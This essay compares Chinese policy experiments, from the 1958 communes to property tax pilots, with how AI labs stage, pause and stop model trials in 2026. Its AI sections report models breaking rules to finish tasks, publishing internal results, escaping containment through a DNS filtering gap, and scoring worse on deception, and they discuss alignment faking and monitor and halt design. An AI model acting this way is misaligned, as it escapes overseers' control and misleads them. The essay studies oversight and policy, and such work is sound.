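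The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated the effect of household farming in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992). The government had also raised the prices it paid for crops in 1979, so simply comparing national harvests before and after would have overstated the effect of household farming. Lin could separate the effects of the two changes because provinces had switched to household farming at different times. He found that it accounted for about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

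Harvests were an excellent measure of whether people were growing more food, but not of other effects, such as the loss of village health schemes. These schemes had relied on the collectives for money and collapsed with them. The share of villages with a scheme fell from about 90% in the late 1970s to about 5% by the mid-1980s.

### The people's communes, 1958

Twenty years earlier, China had reorganised the same countryside in a few months. In April 1958 officials in Suiping county, Henan province, merged 27 farming cooperatives into one of the first people's communes, at Chayashan. Mao toured rural Henan and Shandong in early August and praised the communes. On August 29 the party's leaders resolved to set them up nationwide. By early November about 750,000 cooperatives had become roughly 24,000 communes, containing more than 99% of rural households.

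An average commune had about 5,000 households. Its leaders could send people to distant fields, dams or backyard steel furnaces, and families ate in communal canteens. Nobody had seen how a commune would manage a full farming year, because the oldest were only about six months old when the roll-out was almost complete.

In June 1958, newspapers announced that a plot at Chayashan had yielded nearly 16 tonnes of wheat per hectare, when the national average was below one tonne. Officials elsewhere competed to report higher yields. In December the government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly double the 1957 figure of 195 million. It cut the claim to 250 million the following year, and later official statistics give 200 million. The real increase was therefore under 3%, despite good weather. Famine followed, and the state made it worse by taking too much grain from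 the villages.

A slower roll-out would have exposed fewer people to the communes' early failures, but Beijing would also have needed accurate reports. By the summer of 1959 the communes had existed for a year, and when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap, Mao had him dismissed. Beijing would have learned very little from another year of false reports. Under household farming, by contrast, a family kept whatever it grew above its quota, so it had no reason to deceive itself about the amount, and its neighbours could look at its grain store without asking an official.

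In the early years, people could also decline household farming. This helped even those who accepted it, because they could compare their results with those of villages that kept collective farming. The provinces that delayed also made Lin's estimate possible. In 1958, almost nobody was left outside the communes for comparison. The freedom to decline household farming did not last. The sociologist Jonathan Unger later interviewed people from 28 villages and found that in most of them higher officials had decided on the switch. By the end, Beijing was imposing household farming much as it had imposed the communes, but it now had evidence from several harvests.

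Lin gave the freedom to leave a larger role in an earlier paper, *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959–1961* (1990). It is hard to see how much effort each person puts into farm work. In a voluntary cooperative, hard-working members can threaten to leave if others shirk, which gives everyone a reason to keep working. Once people can't leave, that threat disappears and so does much of the effort. Lin argued that this caused the collapse in output after 1958. His critics replied that farmers had already lost most of their freedom to leave by 1956, and output had not collapsed then. This is a good objection, so losing that freedom was probably one cause among several.

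### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI tested its long-running model in stages, as it described in July 2026. When limited use by staff exposed failures that the usual tests had missed, the company paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access before trying a larger step.

The step had been small in number of users, but the model could work alone for much longer than earlier ones, and this caused the trouble. OpenAI had designed its existing tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and many of its controls checked one action at a time. The step would have looked more cautious than it was to anyone who measured it by the number of people with access.

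Limiting access to a few employees also did not fully contain the model's effects. When the model published research results that it should have kept inside the company, OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but outsiders had already seen the method and later used it in their own work. The method was harmless, and the episode did OpenAI little harm. If the model had published something dangerous, the limit on access would have made no difference.

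Some of the repairs depended on learning why the model had failed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and training for that skill kept the new model aligned for longer. It also says that when models improved on tests built from the real incidents, they behaved more safely in use. This is encouraging, since Anthropic had found that training on cases like the test could raise the score without improving much else. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

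The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the design relies on users not to dismiss real warnings out of habit. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing needless interruptions. Each adjustment widens the trial slightly, because it lets the model do more without a person checking.

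OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is more reassuring if such incidents were frequent before. If they had occurred about once every three weeks, there would be about a 26% chance of four quiet weeks even if the repairs had done nothing, since e^(−4/3) is about 0.26. It would take about nine quiet weeks to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the repairs had done nothing. The calculation assumes steady use, so a developer should measure the quiet period in hours of work by the model rather than in weeks. Ten quiet weeks in which hardly anyone used the model would be poor evidence for giving it to everyone.

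### Do lessons from weaker models carry over?

A model stays the same when more people are given access to it, but when developers replace it with a more capable one, what they learned from the old model may not be true of the new one. This problem arises with every new generation, and the critical try is the extreme case.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned but that alignment may still turn out to be very hard. Hubinger (2025) explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers can correct today's models because people can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. If a model's work becomes too complex to follow, people can no longer judge it this way.

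Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the faults in one model's work but only 50% of those in its successor's, because the successor's work is harder to understand. If each model's work has 100 faults, the reviewers will find 95 in the old model's and 50 in the new one's. The developer will see recorded faults fall by almost half, although the actual number is the same.

People may also be wrong about how misaligned models behave. Most of those caught so far were easy to catch because they misbehaved openly and often wrote out their reasons. Hubinger argues that this might change. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and further training strengthens the ones that do well on its tasks. A weak model would be bad at imitating a real superintelligence, so the misaligned characters that emerge tend to resemble fictional AI villains, who do obvious things like blackmailing people. A stronger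 model could be much better at acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character were misaligned, it might also be good at hiding it.

Hubinger worries most about training on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a business. Such tasks reward a model for gathering money and influence. Enough of this training might produce an agent with consistent long-term goals, and an agent that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to appear aligned during training. Training that rewards only results would then stop correcting it, because its results would already look good. At the start of 2024, Hubinger personally estimated the chance of this becoming catastrophic at 20–25%, compared with 10–15% for misaligned characters. In late 2025, he wrote that developers had done little training of this kind.

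Eight months later OpenAI reported on its long-running model. The report shows how soon a new kind of training can make old tests inadequate. It does not confirm Hubinger's fear, though, because the model broke rules to finish its tasks, not to gain power, and was open about what it was doing.

Theorists face the same problem, because they also have to reason about superintelligence from observations of a world without it. Whether developers prefer theory or trial and error, they can try to make their lessons more likely to carry over, or they can reduce the difference between the conditions where they learn the lessons and the conditions where they apply them.

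To make lessons carry over better, researchers can build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known form of misalignment. Knowing what is wrong lets them check whether their methods detect and correct it. They can then apply the successful methods to models where nobody knows what, if anything, is wrong. Hubinger also has high hopes for interpretability, because a more capable model will be better at behaving well during a test but not necessarily better at not thinking about the test while it does so. Developers could also predict how a new model will behave before they train it, and track how often they are right.

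#### The case for small steps

The alternative is to shorten the distance by making each model only slightly more capable than the last. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that this has made some researchers more optimistic. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, so people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He bases this on the enormous investment new models need, their fairly slow improvement during training, and the extremely smooth progress so far.

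The last of these reasons looks weaker than it did. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text. The measure, on which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.02 used to take about 11 months and now takes about 47 days. A developer that kept to a fixed timetable of safety checks would, without deciding to, be taking steps seven times as large on this measure between checks.

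How much small steps help depends on how risk grows with step size. Suppose a developer has to cover 10 units, and covering them in one step carries a 10% risk of a failure nobody can correct.

- If risk is proportional to step size, ten steps of one unit carry a 1% risk each. The total risk is still almost 10%, so small steps gain very little unless developers learn something between them.
- If risk grows with the square of step size, each small step carries a 0.1% risk and the total is about 1%.
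- If there is also a point on the way where people can no longer check the model's work, and crossing it carries a 5% risk however small the step, the total can't fall below 5%.

The optimists in effect assume that small steps reduce risk more than proportionately. That seems reasonable for ordinary improvements, because developers can see what changed and adjust. Hubinger's argument is about a point beyond which checking fails. Leike also takes that possibility seriously, and told Transformer that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that once people don't understand what a model is doing on many tasks, improving the model would feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, expects many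 methods to start failing with models far beyond human ability.

There may be no single point at which people lose the ability to check a model's work. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". If he is right, people will lose that ability at different times in different fields, perhaps in some kinds of mathematics long before customer service. Developers could then find out how well their methods work in a field where reviewers can no longer check the models but mistakes do little harm, before relying on those methods where mistakes could be disastrous.

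### Waiting before the next model

Small steps do little good if the next one begins before anyone has studied the last. This can happen quickly when developers use each new model to help build the next. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

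Under the limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research and development. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During that time, it will not use a new model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

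Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the proposed wait would probably add much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on one speculative model of how AI would speed up research, but the explanation for the short delays seems sound.

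In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day waits. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it might take six more generations of Claude for self-improving AI to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States does not have nearly that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

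These critics judge the wait mainly by how much time it adds, but it could also give a company time to check its model, even if it hardly delays superintelligence. Sixty days would have been long enough to notice the failures of OpenAI's long-running model if people were using it. But those failures appeared during real work inside the company, and a waiting period restricts some of that work. A company that left its new model idle for 60 days would learn less than one that spent 30 days giving it closely monitored tasks. Anthropic's version rules out only research to improve capabilities, so the company can still study the model or use it for other things. How much good the wait does will depend on what the company does during it and whether a bad result can extend it.

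### Limiting the size of each step

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for direct limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, as Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI would tie the first threshold to people's ability to keep track of models' behaviour. The proposal doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if they didn't.

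Limiting the size of each step requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At one in two, its perplexity would fall to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call loss. Pachocki thinks most of a model's other abilities come from better prediction. Perplexity is also a single number that developers already track, whereas many tests of specific skills soon become too easy.

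Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that developers measure loss after a model has learned to predict text in pretraining but before reinforcement learning, so loss doesn't reflect any ability the model gains later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

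| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that developers can use loss to estimate the least a model will be able to do, but not the most.

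In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how fast progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity has grown about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, capping perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

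Kaplan also objects to that shift because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Proposes a “Speed Limit” for AI, and Anthropic Responds* (ifeng Tech, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore slow the safer part of development while encouraging the riskier part. Hubinger's estimates support this view, since he now puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at only 1–5%.

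Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by changing the training so that a model's loss gets worse but its abilities don't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

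Pachocki anticipated some of this. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. So he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Kaplan wants to add a score for the finished model's general capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests seem most relevant to step size, because how large a step is safe depends on whether people will notice when something goes wrong.

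More measures would make the limit harder to game, but companies would still report their own results, and each calculates loss on its own data. A binding limit would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, just as local officials in 1958 had a reason to make their harvests look larger. Kaplan therefore also proposes placing outside auditors in the companies to check the figures for models that the public never sees.

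## Stopping a trial, and what makes stopping hard

Pausing between steps is useful only if the people running a trial can act on bad news. They need a technical way to go back and enough power to use it. An AI company can often roll back a change in about a day, and a ministry can repeal a rule with a one-page notice. But either may face lock-in, because upsetting the people who benefit from or depend on the product or policy would do it too much harm.

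Lock-in can decide whether a trial is worth starting. In the earlier example of a reform that was more likely to be bad than good, trying it made sense only if the government would reverse a bad reform more than two thirds of the time. Suppose the government recognises 90% of bad reforms, but opponents block the reversal in 30% of those cases. The government then reverses only 63% of bad reforms, which is too few to justify starting the trial.

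### How trials gain defenders

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted that people would ever predict such effects well, so he advised preferring technologies that would be cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available.

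Delayed feedback makes this dilemma worse. If a harmful effect takes 18 months to appear, people have 18 months to build their work and habits around the product before anyone has a reason to withdraw it.

People may also resist a change that most of them would come to like. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that would leave 60 of them better off by 2 and the other 40 worse off by 2. Forty people already know they will gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose about 0.67 on average, or (40 × 2 − 20 × 2) / 60. They vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40. If a government imposed it anyway, everyone would learn how it affected them, and they would vote 60 to 40 to keep it.

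People can repeal a reform they tried and disliked, but a reform they reject never produces the evidence that would change their minds. This problem arises even though nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk. Fernandez and Rodrik mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade over the objections of businesses that later defended the policy.

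A pilot can help by showing what kind of person gains from a policy. But once the policy is in force, ending it is the change that needs a majority. If many of the people who would gain from ending a harmful policy can't tell that they would, a majority can vote to keep it, just as the same uncertainty can lead a majority to reject a good reform.

Early winners can be an even bigger obstacle. In *Winners Take All* (1998), a study of the former communist countries of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, Joel Hellman found that the more damaging opposition to reform came from people who had done well out of its first stage. Some bankers profited from inflation and resisted efforts to end it, and local officials kept competitors out of markets whose profits they shared. These winners wanted reform to stop halfway, where they gained most, rather than be reversed. Many economists had instead expected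 workers and pensioners to stop the reforms, because they lost most at first. Governments that had to face voters and share power with other parties tended to get further with reform, which suggests that winners block it most easily when few other people have a say.

Alwyn Young made a similar argument about China's provinces in *The Razor's Edge* (2000). Under central planning, the state had kept raw materials cheap and manufactured goods expensive, so factories made large profits. When reform gave local governments more control over money, many built their own factories to capture those profits. They then protected the factories by blocking goods from other provinces and keeping local raw materials at home. Partial reform thus created new trade barriers and gave officials a reason to defend them.

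Young's evidence is disputed. He relied partly on signs that the provinces' mixes of goods were becoming more similar, but Carsten Holz re-examined the data in *No Razor's Edge* (2009) and argued that the data didn't show rising barriers. Provinces certainly fought over wool and silk cocoons in the 1980s, but it is much less certain that China's markets as a whole were splitting up.

Dewatripont and Roland showed that gradual reform can be easier to start because people know they can turn back. If Hellman is right, it can also be harder to finish, since each stage gives some people a reason to oppose the next.

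### How Chinese trials ended

Wang and Yang found that when a Chinese pilot failed, the ministry usually stopped adding sites. That way the ministry didn't have to admit a mistake, and local leaders kept the credit for taking part. But an official who has the same idea ten years later may find the pilot's announcement and no account of what went wrong. People at the original sites may also go on living under a policy that nobody wants to extend or defend. A successful trial can be left running this way too, as Yicheng's two-child pilot was for thirty years.

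Beijing also ended some trials for reasons other than failure. Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, mention experiments with local elections in Sichuan province, which the central government halted although they were widely popular. In Shunde, in Guangdong province, the auctioning of state-owned firms was much disputed locally, yet it became national policy after gaining recognition from Beijing. A central government that can stop any trial is well protected against local lock-in, but it may also stop trials that work.

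#### The retreat from price reform in 1988

The most dramatic stop was to a plan to end price controls, and it came before the reform had properly begun. Under the dual-track system, a ton of steel had both a low planned price and a much higher market price. Officials and well-connected traders could buy at the planned price and sell at the market price, and the public resented it. In 1988 Deng Xiaoping pressed for a quick end to the remaining controls. Isabella Weber recounts this in *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021).

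In mid-August 1988 the party's leaders approved a plan to free most prices over about five years. When state media reported this on August 19, people rushed to withdraw their savings and buy goods before prices rose. By the end of the month the government had promised not to make any large price changes that year, and in September it turned to controlling inflation. Consumer prices rose almost 19% in 1988.

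The leaders abandoned the plan in under two weeks, even though Deng had personally backed it. They could do so because the harm was immediate, visible in every city, and impossible for local officials to conceal. But withdrawing the plan couldn't undo the expectation of higher prices that the announcement had created, and that expectation had caused much of the panic. The retreat also left the two prices in place, so people could keep profiting from the gap between them. Anger about inflation and profiteering contributed to the protests of the following spring.

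The government resumed price reform in smaller steps after inflation had fallen and planned and market prices had moved closer together. By 1993 the market set the prices of more than 90% of retail goods. Stopping had delayed the reform by several years but hadn't ended it.

#### The property tax pilots

Shanghai and Chongqing began a trial tax on homes in January 2011, and the trial neither spread to other cities nor stopped. Both cities taxed only a small part of the market. Shanghai applied the tax mainly to newly bought second homes, at 0.4% or 0.6% a year, and exempted 60 square metres for each member of the household. Chongqing mainly taxed villas and expensive new flats, at 0.5% to 1.2%. Neither city raised much money from the tax.

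The property tax pilots in Shanghai and Chongqing taught people little about how such a tax affects house prices. Bai, Li and Ouyang (2014), in *Property Taxes and Home Prices*, used prices in other cities to estimate how prices in each pilot city would have moved without the tax. They found that the tax lowered average prices in Shanghai by 11–15% and raised them in Chongqing by 10–12%, perhaps because buyers there switched from expensive homes to cheaper ones. Du and Zhang (2015), using a similar approach in *Home-Purchase Restriction, Property Tax and Housing Price in China*, found that the tax slightly slowed price growth in Chongqing and had no clear effect in Shanghai. Such disagreement is to be expected, because there were only two pilot cities, their taxes differed, and new limits on home buying were introduced at about the same time.

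In October 2021 China's legislature authorised a new five-year round of pilots. That month the Wall Street Journal reported strong resistance inside the party, and said a proposal to include about 30 cities had shrunk to about ten. In March 2022 the finance ministry said conditions weren't right for expanding the trial that year. By then the original pilots had been running for 11 years.

Theories of lock-in explain much of this. Most urban families in China own their homes, so they could foresee paying the tax but not what they might gain from the services it funded. Many officials own homes too. Local governments earned a great deal from selling land, and a tax that lowered house prices would have threatened that income. In 2022 the government also had a reasonable case for delay, because the property market was already in trouble. But nobody in 2011 had set a deadline for extending, changing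 or repealing the tax, so the government could always find a reason to wait.

### Experimentation under Xi Jinping

A government can also discourage officials from starting trials. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened since Xi Jinping became China's leader in 2012. Teets and Hasmath argued in 2020 that experimentation had fallen notably because local officials had less reason to try anything new. They still found some experimentation, which they attributed to weak enforcement of the new incentives, the influence of colleagues and the personalities of particular policymakers, but they doubted it was enough to sustain further reform. Luo, Wang and Yang's finding that local adaptation fell after 2013 is consistent with their argument.

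Heffer and Schubert reached a different conclusion after examining more than 3,000 regulations issued by ten cities between 2010 and 2019. They counted a regulation as experimental if its opening passages authorised, called for or built on trials, pilots, new models or similar efforts. In every city, the share of experimental regulations dipped at some point between 2012 and 2014, early in Xi's anti-corruption campaign. The share had risen again by 2016, and over the whole decade it fell slightly in one city and did not fall in the others.

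Heffer and Schubert attribute the recovery to a change in what officials had to fear. Earlier leaders had permitted local experiments and later rewarded them, but officials who did nothing were fairly safe. From 2015 the party punished officials for inaction, and in 2019 it adopted a rule denying good evaluations or promotion to those who lacked enterprise. Heffer and Schubert call this "experimentation under pressure". An official could still get into trouble for a trial that failed or crossed a political line, but refusing to experiment had become risky too.

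One of their two case studies is from Foshan, a rich city in Guangdong. In 2013 its commerce bureau advertised for foreigners to work in local government and attract investment. It asked the city for approval and money three months later, when the project was well under way. In 2014 the Ministry of Commerce declared the project an example for others. This older style of experimentation survived into Xi's first years, but Foshan had long experience of acting before it had approval.

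Counting documents can't show how bold the experiments were. City officials who expect punishment for inaction have a good reason to call routine work a pilot, so the number of pilots could rise while officials took fewer risks. That would make both groups of researchers partly right. Heffer and Schubert acknowledge that two cases can't support big claims. Their evidence that officials felt pressure to experiment is much stronger than their evidence that officials tried many things Beijing hadn't already asked for.

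The rural reform zones suggest that the kind of experiment has changed too. *Institutionalized trial and error* counts 226 projects in these zones from 2010 to 2019, of which 144 directly affected national or provincial legislation. Before 2010, a zone often developed an idea and then persuaded Beijing to recognise it. Since then, the central government has set the tasks and local governments have applied to carry them out. The projects may therefore have affected legislation so often because they closely matched what Beijing already wanted.

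These zones have better arrangements for stopping. Officials must assess a project before it can go into a second year, and outside experts take part in the evaluation. An annual report covers less successful efforts as well as those that might spread. A zone that is rated unqualified twice loses its status. How well these rules keep pilots from fading away without anyone learning from them depends largely on whether local officials report honestly. Each assessment begins with the officials' own account, and pressure to experiment gives them little reason to describe a failure.

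### The return of GPT-4o

The history of GPT-4o shows both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to the model in April 2025, when the update was only days old and many users were glad to see it go, but removing the model itself was much harder.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for about 15 months. OpenAI considered the new model better, and moving everyone to it must have seemed a simple improvement. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved, while others described it as a friend or companion and said they felt bereaved. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and it soon returned. He later said that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake.

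OpenAI tried again in January 2026, giving about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Several families had meanwhile sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

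OpenAI withdrew the model in August for product reasons, not safety reasons, so we can't tell from this case what it would have done if it had believed the model was dangerous. It might have refused to bring the model back. But the protest shows that a model can gain defenders quickly, and that those who care most can be few. OpenAI restored the model first for paying users, as one would expect of a business.

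OpenAI had been trying to reduce the model's readiness to agree with users, which is hard to separate from the warmth that made some of them so loyal. When people like a fault, they have a reason to resist its correction. Training a model on users' approval is enough to cause this resistance, even if the model has no wish to survive.

OpenAI had given users time to move, and most of them had found the newer models good enough, which probably made the second attempt easier. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available. It suggests that a developer can undo some dependence if it has months to do so, which it may not have after discovering a dangerous fault.

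### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has stopped work on unreleased models more readily. In July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown in August, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

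The second reason for the slowdown was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The company also adopted a stopping rule. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Miles Brundage complained about in 2025, since work stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

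#### The shutdown that failed

Five weeks after the announcement, an incident tested these arrangements. On September 20 a research model was answering questions in an environment that should have given it only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of domain name requests, which computers send to look up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

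Detection worked well here, but the means of stopping the run did not. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run within half an hour. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, and the delay did little harm. But a model copying itself to other computers could have done a great deal in the same time.

On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's reason. Its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so it was sensible to stop everything that relied on it, not only the run that had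 disproved it.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) reports that the training had already penalised this kind of escape, and that the company would start a new run with more alignment work. Starting again was more expensive than repairing the filter and continuing, but it avoided the risk of keeping a model that had learned to get round restrictions despite the penalty.

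#### A faster way to stop

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new halt system. Every research job that uses one of the company's frontier models needs permission from a central system each time it asks the model for output. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, the system marks it as ended and the next request fails. The Chinese news site ifeng's *OpenAI Deploys “Control Room” System* (2026) explains that stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored briefly, and that the company is trying to make it immediate. If the central system breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, jobs can't get permission and the models stop. A failure like the one in September should therefore lead to a halt instead of another two and a half hours of running.

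Even when the halt itself takes 35 seconds, the whole response takes longer, and most of the delay now comes from noticing the problem and deciding whether the alert is false. With September's detection times, the model would have stopped about 19 minutes after the incident began. It could take longer if people had to review the alert first, since the company's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to decide whether it was false. The monitors can pause some jobs without waiting for a person, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Safety Measures in Three Stages* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

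The system also can't undo what a model has already done. It prevents further output from OpenAI's own computers, but if a model had sent a program or a copy of its weights elsewhere, either could run without OpenAI's permission.

#### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the next month. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered keeping to what it had permission to do and reporting accurately what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't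 Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is probably the best evidence that a leading lab can act on a bad alignment result. The model was nearly ready to sell, it had harmed nobody outside the company, and its faults were a matter of degree. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a release, and here it did so.

But the decision was closer to a delay than a cancellation. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. No customer had used GPT-6.1, so nobody could complain about losing it. Because of selection pressure, outsiders couldn't judge the version that succeeded without knowing how many had failed.

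### Stopping while rivals continue

OpenAI has attempted three kinds of stop, and stopping was harder when more people depended on the thing being stopped. It paused research runs within days or hours, gave up a model that was about to go on sale, and needed two attempts to retire a model that the public had used for more than a year. Beijing Business Today points out that ChatGPT and the company's services for other businesses carried on as usual during the September pause. Although the pauses are good evidence that a lab can interrupt its own research, they do little to show that it could switch off a product that brings in much of its income.

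The pauses were also short. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. The second pause ended on October 1, eleven days after the incident, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Two weeks after announcing the August slowdown, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it required stronger safeguards for the model's release. That may have been the right decision, but the company's highest level of concern about hacking led to a release with conditions rather than a stop.

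Short pauses aren't necessarily a bad sign. A pause should last as long as the repair, and a company that can resume quickly will be more willing to stop the next time. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outsiders can't easily tell whether the work resumed because the problem was solved or because further delay had become too expensive.

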